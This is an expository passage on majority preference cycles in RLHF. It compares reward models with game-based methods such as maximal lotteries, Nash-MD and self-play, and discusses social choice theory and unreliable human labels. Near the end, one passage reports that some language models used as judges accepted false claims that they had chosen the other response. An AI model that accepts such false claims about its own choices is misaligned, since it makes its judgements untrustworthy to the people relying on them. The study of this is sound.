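In a test with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all, the models learned in two stages. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, as they learned which response was best. We would expect 75% at this stage because the best response is in three of the six pairs, and guessing gets half of the other three right. Accuracy then rose towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage faster than a General Preference Model with four numbers and ended up more accurate. A General Preference Model with only two numbers never learned the cycle.

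The differences were much smaller on RewardBench 2, where most prompts have one good response and three worse ones. The table shows the best result for each type of model.

| Type of model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The hybrid beats Bradley–Terry by 1.7 points with the smaller language model and 0.9 with the larger one. Removing single components changed the hybrid's average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, so a lead of 0.9 could depend on details of the design. The paper emphasises the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 39.2% against 37.3% with one language model and 74.5% against 73.5% with the other. These scores are consistent with a test of 102 questions, which would mean the hybrid got two more right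 with the first model and one more with the second.

Training doesn't fully separate the ranking from the cyclic part. In theory, the vectors should average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). The cyclic part probably learned some of the ranking too, so developers can't use its size to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

### A separate reward for each group

If a cycle comes from disagreement between groups, developers could train one reward function per group. In the headache example, giving rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to a labeller's favourite, second and third responses reproduces all of that labeller's choices. If a user was known to share Labeller 2's preferences, the chatbot could give that user the thorough answer despite the cycle in the labellers' combined choices.

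To fit separate rewards for different people or groups, developers would need to know which labeller made each comparison, or at least have enough comparisons from each person to sort people into groups. Many preference datasets don't record this. Separate rewards also can't represent a cycle in one person's preferences.

When a user's group is unknown, the chatbot still has to combine the groups' preferences. Averaging the three rewards gives every headache answer a score of 1, so they tie. With other numbers the average would rank the answers, but that average is again a single reward function. Averaging would also give more influence to groups whose members choose more consistently, because the Bradley–Terry model gives them larger reward gaps. If the groups vote on each pair of answers instead, the cycle returns.

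### The maximal lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a rule from voting theory, the maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities to the responses and picks one at random accordingly. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each choose a response, possibly at random, without seeing the other's choice, and a randomly chosen labeller picks the winner. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. A maximal lottery is a mix of responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other response or mix. Munos and colleagues call the same thing a Nash equilibrium, and Swamy and colleagues call it a minimax winner.

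With a finite number of responses, a maximal lottery always exists. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every such game has a value, v. The first player has a mix that wins with probability at least v against anything, and the second player has a mix that never lets the first win more often than v. If v were not one half, one player could guarantee winning more than half the time. The other could do the same by copying that mix, since both have the same options, but they can't both win more than half the time against each other. So v is one half, and the first player's mix is a maximal lottery.

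Suppose that P(A ≻ B) = 0.60, P(B ≻ C) = 0.65 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.70. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses in the lottery. Here the lottery must break even against each response:

- Against A, it gains 20 points when it plays C and loses 10 when it plays B, so 20c = 10b.
- Against B, it gains 10 points when it plays A and loses 15 when it plays C, so 10a = 15c.
- Against C, it gains 15 points when it plays B and loses 20 when it plays A, so 15b = 20a.

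The three probabilities must add up to 1, which gives a = 1/3, b = 4/9 and c = 2/9. In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, and here those margins are 15, 20 and 10 points.

The lottery differs from what a reward model would learn. The average preference probabilities, or Borda scores, are 45% for A and 52.5% for both B and C. A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would therefore give B and C the same reward and rank A last. The lottery picks A more often than C because A beats B, which it picks most often.

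With more responses, a computer can find the lottery by linear programming. Adding copies of a response doesn't change the total probability that the response and its copies receive. If we add a reworded version of B that every labeller likes exactly as much, the two versions together get the 4/9 that B had alone. This avoids the vote-splitting that can happen when a reward model learns from lists containing near-identical responses.

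Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair of responses is tied, the lottery always picks the same response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. A response that the lottery always picks must win or tie against every other, so without ties it is the Condorcet winner. Conversely, if there is a Condorcet winner, any mix that includes another response wins less than half the time against it. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, so the lottery always picks the fourth.

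If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, and these are the only responses, a maximal lottery always picks A, so it is not a form of proportional representation. The method preserves minority preferences only when there is no Condorcet winner, though Liu and colleagues describe it as preserving them.

### Approaching the lottery with Nash-MD

A language model can write far too many different responses for linear programming to find the lottery, so the model has to learn it through training. If the preferences contain a cycle, repeatedly training the model to beat its latest version can keep it going around that cycle, as described in the previous section.

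Nash-MD, the method that Munos and colleagues introduced, reduces this circling by blending the current model with the model that training started from. The blend is the opponent for the next step:

1. For each response, raise the current model's probability to a power slightly below 1, such as 0.9, and the starting model's to the remaining power, 0.1. Multiply the two and rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1.
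2. Work out how often each response would win against this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each response by e^(η × win rate), where η is the size of the step, and rescale again.
4. Repeat with smaller steps.

In the even cycle with two-thirds majorities, suppose the current model gives A half of the time and B and C a quarter each, while the starting model gave all three equally often. The opponent in step 1 plays A 48% of the time and the others 26% each. C wins 54% of the time against this opponent, A 50% and B 46%. With η = 1, the new probabilities are 48% for A, 25% for B and 27% for C. Without the blend, A would have stayed at 50%. The pull towards the starting model is small, but it acts at every step and eventually stops the circling.

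Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps the model's distance from the target is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The target is the solution of the game with this penalty, so it isn't exactly the maximal lottery. A weaker penalty brings the target closer to the lottery, but halving τ makes the bound four times larger. The bound applies to the latest version of the model, so developers don't need to store earlier ones.

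It isn't feasible to compute the win rate of every response for a real language model. The practical version samples one response from the current model and one from an opponent, compares them with a preference model, and uses the result as the reward.

In 2024, Munos and colleagues reported the method's first experiments, on summarising online posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The judge preferred the best version of Nash-MD to ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. A model trained only against the latest version of itself won 48.9% of the time against RLHF, and one trained only against the starting model won 14.8%. The researchers said the experiments weren't meant to show that one method was superior, partly because RLHF used a reward model and Nash-MD used a preference model, and the two might have differed in quality.

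### Self-play with win rates

The method from Swamy and colleagues trains one model without a separate opponent. The model writes several responses, and a judge compares every pair. Each response's reward is its win rate against the others. An ordinary reinforcement learning step then makes the responses with high win rates more likely, and the process repeats with new responses.

Developers can train one model to act as both players because the game is the same for each. If two identical models played each other and each learned from its results, they would face the same opponent, make the same update and remain identical.

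Each response still gets a single number in each round, which gives a ranking. But the win rates depend on what the model currently writes, so the ranking changes as the model does. Swamy and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF behaves similarly if developers retrain the reward model on fresh responses often enough.

The theorem covers the average of all the versions produced during training, which gets closer to a maximal lottery over time. The latest version may keep cycling without settling. The average approaches the maximal lottery faster when one option clearly beats all the others.

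In their 2024 experiments, three simulated populations had different rankings of three options. Self-play found the maximal lottery almost exactly for a range of population sizes, while a reward model usually led to a single option. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot with a judge that always preferred positions a little further round a circle, and the robot kept circling instead of settling in one place. But when they flipped some of the judge's verdicts at random, self-play did noticeably worse than a reward model on some tasks. A reward model learns from many comparisons at once, which averages out some of the errors.

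Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried self-play on a language model, Gemma 2 2B, by asking it to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated people for each test. When the preferences formed an even cycle, the model named each colour about a third of the time after self-play, but always said green after RLHF. In their earlier example, where blue is the Condorcet winner but red has the highest Borda score, the model named blue after self-play and red after RLHF. With only red and blue available, it named blue after either method. These results confirm that self-play can work in a language model as the theory predicts, although choosing between three words is much easier than writing an answer.

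### Letting a second response improve the first

Pásztor and colleagues change the game so that the players take turns. A Leader gives a response, and a Follower reads it and tries to write one that people would prefer. The method is called Stackelberg learning, after an economic model of firms that act one after the other.

In the numerical example, the Follower would answer A with C, B with A, and C with B. The Leader would then win 30% of the time with A, 40% with B and 35% with C, so it should always choose B. Choosing at random wouldn't help, because the Follower sees the response before replying. Without penalties, the Leader can therefore always use a single response, the one whose lowest win rate against any reply is highest.

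The Follower is useful when someone asks for another answer. In an even cycle of three responses, it gives a different response each time, so the user sees all three within three tries. Two tries include the user's favourite 67% of the time. Pásztor and colleagues compare this with two independent draws from a maximal lottery, which include the favourite 56% of the time. The Follower does better here because it doesn't repeat responses, so a lottery that skipped those the user had already seen would do equally well.

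In training, one network can play both roles. To act as the Follower, it receives the Leader's response and an instruction to improve it. The experiments used HelpSteer2, a dataset of human judgements, and a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table shows how often a preference model preferred the response from the method in each row.

| Method | Against RLHF | Against Nash-MD |
| --- | --- | --- |
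| Nash-MD | 60.7% | – |
| Leader | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Follower | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The Leader and Nash-MD were about equally good. The Follower did better than both, but it had the advantage of seeing a first attempt, and each of its answers takes two generations.

A larger test used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as the starting model. On AlpacaEval, after a correction for response length, the win rates were 44.6% for the Follower, 35.0% for the Leader, 33.4% for a version of the same model trained with DPO, and 8.8% for the starting model. On IFEval, which checks whether responses follow precise instructions, the DPO model scored highest, with 75.2%, and the Follower lowest, with 61.9%. The Leader scored 71.7% and the starting model 67.5%. The methods were trained with different judges, so the comparison with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the game.

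### Random answers and near-ties

A maximal lottery can give two people different answers to the same question, which Pásztor and colleagues consider undesirable when consistency matters. It would be uncomfortable in the headache example, where one user might be told to take a painkiller and another to phone a doctor. A defender can reply that chatbots already choose their words partly at random, and that the lottery randomises only when no response beats all the others. Developers who want the same answer every time could use the Leader's choice instead, or draw from the lottery once for each prompt and keep the result.

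Near-ties are a more awkward problem because a change of two percentage points can almost completely reverse the model's behaviour. In an earlier example, 51% preferred A to B, 98% preferred B to C, and 51% preferred C to A. The lottery for these preferences picks A 96% of the time and each of the others 2%. If only 49% preferred A to B, B would beat both A and C, and the lottery would always pick B. Developers would need nearly 10,000 labels for a single pair to measure a preference to within one percentage point.

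This doesn't happen in the three-type example from Munos and colleagues, because all the majorities there are well above one half.

The mistake may do little harm, however. If no preference probability changes by more than 2 percentage points, the old lottery still wins at least 48% of the time against any alternative. Adding a penalty to the game can also make the lottery change more gradually. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, which uses the same kind of game to compare AI agents, proves that a suitable penalty gives the game exactly one solution and limits how far errors in the preferences can move it. A stronger penalty tightens this limit but moves the solution further from the true lottery.

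### The cost of training

The game-based methods require more judging than classic RLHF. A reward model can score a single response, while a preference model needs a second one to compare it with. Self-play requires several responses to each prompt, and the number of comparisons grows quickly if the judge compares them in pairs. Nash-MD also has to run two models, because it needs responses from a blend of them.

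Vector models reduce the computation needed for comparisons, because the judge reads each response only once. But they don't correct wrong judgements. If random errors create an apparent cycle, a more flexible model can learn it, and a lottery will then spread probability over responses that labellers don't value equally. A single ranking can't represent the false cycle, which may explain part of the advantage that reward models had in the noisy control tasks.

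### Do cycles explain the gains?

A method that can represent cycles may score higher on benchmarks for other reasons. A better test of whether representing cycles helps is to keep the training algorithm the same and change only the model that supplies the preferences. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B and two game-based algorithms, comparing Bradley–Terry rewards with the General Preference Model.

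After three rounds of training, the General Preference Model produced a higher AlpacaEval win rate than Bradley–Terry in all four comparisons. But its responses were also longer, and after correcting for length, its win rate was lower in all four. In one comparison, it won 41.5% against 38.6% for Bradley–Terry before the correction, and 39.0% against 40.4% after it. Its responses were 65% longer on average. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect the judge's bias toward long answers.

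*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) reports better results for its hybrid. With Gemma 2 9B, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 38.4% before training to 48.8% with Bradley–Terry rewards and 52.2% with the hybrid. Bradley–Terry, which can't represent cycles, therefore achieved about three quarters of the hybrid's gain. In a smaller test on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the hybrid scored 46.8% and Bradley–Terry 40.9%.

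But the hybrid's training algorithm was different too. It gives extra weight to the ranking at first and gradually brings in the cyclic part. In the main experiments, the weights were 2 for the ranking and 0 for the cyclic part in the first round, and 1.58 and 0.42 by the third. The best results therefore came from a schedule that relied mostly on the ranking. In the smaller test, the hybrid's AlpacaEval score was 44.75% with this schedule and 43.0% without it.

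A more direct experiment would first use a large group of people to find prompts with real majority cycles, and a matching set of prompts without them. Developers could then train two models with the same algorithm, data and response length, one using Bradley–Terry rewards and the other using a preference model that can represent cycles. If representing cycles helps, the second model's advantage should appear mainly on the prompts that have them.

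## Should a majority cycle be respected?

Preserving a cycle is worth extra computation only if the cycle should influence what a model does. Many economists and philosophers consider cyclic preferences irrational. If they are right, a reward function that removes a cycle might be correcting a mistake.

### The money pump

Suppose someone owns laptop A. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any laptop for one she likes better. A dealer offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She accepts all three trades and ends up with her original laptop and $3 less. After ten rounds she has lost $30. Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses such cases to defend transitivity and the other conditions of expected utility theory.

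She could avoid the loss by planning ahead. She knows that if she swaps C for B, she will then pay to get A back. The second trade therefore amounts to giving up C for A, and she prefers C to A, so she refuses it. She keeps C, having paid $1 for a swap she wanted.

But a dealer can exploit people who plan ahead by making different offers. She starts with A again, and the dealer announces three offers in advance:

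1. She can pay $1 to keep A and end the trading.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B for free, which also ends the trading.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C for free.

She knows she would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between paying $1 to keep A and ending up with B, so she pays. Yet she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

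Someone who resolves at the start to refuse every offer, and sticks to it, can't be exploited. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts this but argues that rationality doesn't require such resolve. It also questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational.

In 1964, the economist Gordon Tullock gave a simpler argument that doesn't involve trading. If the person is offered all three options at once and picks A, she must prefer it to both B and C, which contradicts her supposed preference for C over A. Picking B or C leads to a similar contradiction, so Tullock concluded that nobody really has cyclic preferences.

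His argument assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, since it requires a choice from three options to agree with choices from pairs. People violate this condition in experiments on the attraction effect, so someone's choice from all three options doesn't rule out a cycle in her pairwise preferences.

### When a cycle is reasonable

Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, accept that transitivity is a powerful requirement but deny that it always overrides other considerations. In one of their examples, a gambler bets on races between two of three runners. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 65% of the time. The gambler should back A against B, B against C, and C against A.

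These choices form a cycle, but the money pump soon stops. If the gambler has backed A against B, an offer to move the bet to C is worthless, because C isn't in the race. The gambler might pay to change the race to C against A and then back C, which raises the chance of winning from 55% to 65%. No other race offers a better chance of winning, so the gambler won't pay for another change.

The cycle is reasonable here because the value of betting on a runner depends on the opponent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit contrast this with choosing a pie, where enjoyment depends mainly on the pie eaten. A chatbot's answer is usually like the pie, because the user reads one response and never sees the alternatives. A developer trying to top a leaderboard of head-to-head comparisons is more like the gambler.

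### Why the argument is weaker for groups

We can ask a person with cyclic preferences to reconsider them, but a majority cycle can arise even when every labeller has a consistent ranking, so there may be nothing for anyone to reconsider. Bar-Hillel and Margalit write that "societies can hardly be said to have preferences at all", and they attribute the cycle to majority rule. They also cite the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who argued in 1970 that transitivity is an unreasonable demand on group choice because it conflicts with majority rule.

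A group can still lose money. Suppose the three headache labellers vote on each swap, and the two who support it split the $1 fee. After a full cycle, each labeller has paid $1 and the group is back to the option it started with. This is a good reason to have a rule for ending the votes, but it doesn't show that anyone's preferences are faulty.

Stopping after two votes makes the result arbitrary. In a cycle of three responses, if two face each other first and the winner then faces the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner.

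Whether transitivity matters also depends on whose interests are at stake. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that a benevolent dictator could reasonably follow the majority of the people affected, even if this produces a cycle. But doctors voting on one patient's treatment are all trying to serve the same person's welfare, so their choices should perhaps be transitive. Labellers who judge whether medical advice is safe are like the doctors, while labellers who say which tone they enjoy are more like the people affected by the dictator's decision.

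### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that cycles are part of a wider problem. Suppose there are at least three responses and a finite number of labellers, each of whom ranks all the responses, with ties allowed. We want a rule that turns every possible set of rankings into one group ranking, which must be a total preorder. Arrow's theorem is that no such rule satisfies all three of these conditions:

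- **Unanimity:** if every labeller prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each labeller ranks A and B.
- **No dictator:** there is no labeller whose preferences the group ranking always follows.

Independence here concerns labellers' opinions of other responses, rather than whether those responses are available.

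Majority voting on each pair satisfies all three conditions but sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking. A reward function always produces a ranking, so a method that derives rewards from every possible set of rankings must violate one of the conditions. Copying one labeller's ranking makes that labeller a dictator, and using a fixed ranking regardless of the labellers' preferences violates unanimity. The Borda score, which ranks responses in the same order as Bradley–Terry rewards when all pairs are equally common, violates independence. In the earlier colour example, the order of red and blue depended on where people ranked green.

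The theorem doesn't apply if developers don't need a rule that works for every possible set of rankings. When an odd number of labellers have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting satisfies all three conditions and produces a ranking. The theorem also doesn't apply to a maximal lottery, because it outputs probabilities rather than a ranking.

Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often problems occur or which condition to give up. Arrow said he had proved only that every system can work badly at times. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, reject the conclusion that direct public input can't work, because which conditions are worth having depends on the decision. They also point out that voters usually judge the same fixed set of candidates, while a reward model has to score responses that no labeller has seen.

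There is also a case for giving up independence, which rules out considering how far apart a labeller ranks two responses. A labeller who ranks seven responses between A and B may care more about the choice between A and B than one who ranks them next to each other. Arrow's theorem also doesn't cover rules that use ratings of how good each response is, and those ratings are central to the best defence of a single ranking.

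### How much people care

Majority voting counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. Suppose the headache labellers get the following benefits, or utilities, from each answer.

| | A (brief) | B (thorough) | C (cautious) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labeller 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Labeller 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Labeller 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The majorities still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 2 to 1, but B has the highest average utility. Switching from B to A would raise Labeller 1's utility by only 0.1 and Labeller 3's by 0.5, while lowering Labeller 2's by 1. Someone who wants to maximise average utility should therefore ignore the majority for A over B and rank the responses by their averages.

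This supports one particular ranking, which a reward model won't necessarily learn. If the labellers always pick the response they prefer, the votes form a cycle with equal margins, and Bradley–Terry gives all three responses the same reward. If Labeller 1 valued B at 0.1 instead of 0.9, B's average would fall to 0.37, the lowest of the three, but the votes would be identical, so no method could distinguish the two cases from the votes alone.

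Comparing utilities between people is also controversial. Doubling all of Labeller 3's numbers wouldn't change any of her preferences, but C would then have the highest average, at 0.83. Many economists have argued that we can't learn which scale is right by observing people's choices. Arrow once thought ratings were meaningless for this reason but later changed his mind.

Even if we can compare utilities, we could aim for something other than the highest average. Always answering B gives Labeller 3 a utility of zero. A lottery that chooses each answer a third of the time lowers the average to 0.54, but gives the labellers expected utilities of 0.63, 0.5 and 0.5. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* discusses Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, as one way to favour outcomes that are acceptable to more people. Nash welfare applied to these expected utilities would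 favour the lottery, because the product for always answering B is zero.

### What comparisons can guarantee

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average utility a method can lose because it uses only comparisons. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average utility they could have had.

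They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(a person picks A over B) = σ(β × (u(A) − u(B))).

A larger β makes choices more consistent. If β is 5, someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but when the gap is 0.1, they pick the better response only 62% of the time. We can therefore learn something about how much people care from how often they waver, but not always enough to find the best response.

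The table shows the results for unlimited data.

| Method | Worst-case distortion as β grows | If β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least 2.53 |
| Maximal lottery (Nash method) | About β/2 | 2.53 |
| Reward model without a penalty for moving away from the starting model | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Between 2.53 and 6.42 |
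| Reward model kept close to the starting model | Can grow exponentially, or be unlimited | – |

The exact limit for the Nash method is (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)), and no method can guarantee a better one from one comparison per person when there are many responses. The Nash method keeps this guarantee even when the model can move only a limited distance from its starting point, because its mix of responses is preferred at least half the time to every permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average utility.

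Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5 and about 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority almost always picks the special response, and the majority, being nearly indifferent, picks it slightly less than half the time. Overall, every pair splits evenly, so no method can identify the special response, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other. This example contains no majority cycle, so the loss comes from missing information about how strongly people prefer a response, not from forcing preferences into an order.

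Gölz and colleagues also explain why a reward model can do much worse when developers penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular response, C, that the starting model hardly ever gives. Training then fits the reward model mainly to predict how other responses compare with C, and it may rank two of those responses, A and B, in the wrong order. If the penalty prevents the language model from giving C often, the choice between A and B depends on those unreliable rewards. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the starting model's own responses.

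These are worst cases, and a method with a weaker guarantee can still do better on a given prompt. If the labellers in the utility table choose with β = 5, the majorities still form a cycle, with 52% preferring A to B, 64% B to C, and 62% C to A. But B now has the highest Borda score, because Labeller 1 often wavers between A and B. A reward model trained equally on all pairs would therefore rank B highest, which gives an average utility of 0.63. The maximal lottery would pick A 51% of the time, B 43% and C 6%, averaging 0.56.

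Losses may also be much smaller in practice. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off of several overlapping groups averaged 1.28 for the Nash method, which served everyone the same mix of coffees, and 1.08 for the paper's own method, which used group membership to vary the mix. In the headache example, giving each labeller their favourite answer would raise the average utility to 1.

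Developers could also ask for more information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes models in which, under certain conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to work out what types of people make up the population. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Labels that may not be preferences

Both sides of this argument assume that labels reflect something people want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine the labels. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of answer:

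- Non-attitudes, which people give because someone asked, without having an opinion.
- Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time.
- Measurement artifacts, which come from problems such as a misunderstood task.

In two datasets with scores from 0 to 100, some people rated very similar items differently. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, a person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 cases (36%). But four of the seven prompt pairs in PluriHarms differed in meaning, so people had good reason to score them differently. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 17% of the differences were larger than 30 points.

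In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person gave different scores to the same response to the same prompt. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They chose these cases because the scores conflicted, so the proportions don't describe labels in general. They also inferred the categories partly from the content, without knowing what the raters were thinking.

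In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The remaining verdicts aren't necessarily better, because someone who rates everything near 100 will look consistent, and removing inconsistent raters may also remove people with a more permissive view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

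Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested people for choice blindness, the failure to notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked them to explain why it was better. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected response instead. People failed to report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

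Some people praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected. Others didn't report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Failing to report a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary, because the person may have had a good reason and forgotten it, or may have been reluctant to object. To test whether the choices were stable, Wu would have needed to show people the same pairs again.

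AI judges weren't a reliable solution. Wu tested 15 language models by falsely telling them they had chosen the other response. Nine almost always noticed, but the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu removed the judges' earlier reasoning from the conversation, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim rose from 1.5% to 52%.

Wu also reversed some of the labels used to train two small reward models. Reversing 16% of them at random halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses in one model, and reversing 33% halved it in the other. Accuracy fell much less, which is partly to be expected because random reversals shrink reward gaps without necessarily changing their order. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. If unstable choices are mostly among close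 pairs, as seems likely, random reversals will understate the harm.

### Three explanations for a cycle

Neither study measured cycles, but unstable labels give developers a reason to investigate a cycle before preserving it. Labellers' answers to further questions can help identify the cycle's cause.

| Cause | What happens when labellers answer again | What developers could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
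| Noise | The cycle usually disappears as labels accumulate | Collect more labels for each pair |
| Disagreement | Each labeller repeats their own ranking, and the cycle remains | Choose a rule for combining preferences, or vary the response by user |
| Construction on the spot | The cycle may remain, but changes when the wording or presentation changes | Show all the responses together, or ask a clearer question |

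A person's repeated ratings in PRISM suggest noise when they vary for no apparent reason. They suggest construction when different considerations could have seemed important each time, as with a neutral reply to a question about whether a celebrity is a good role model. Wu's results are harder to interpret, but someone who will defend either response probably has little at stake in which one the model gives. There is less reason to let a cycle built from such choices influence training than one built from firm disagreements.

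A majority cycle can persist when the question is repeated and still come from unclear instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could give the same ranking every time, and together their rankings could form a stable majority cycle. It would look like a conflict of values, but the three might agree if the instructions specified which kind of help the user wanted.
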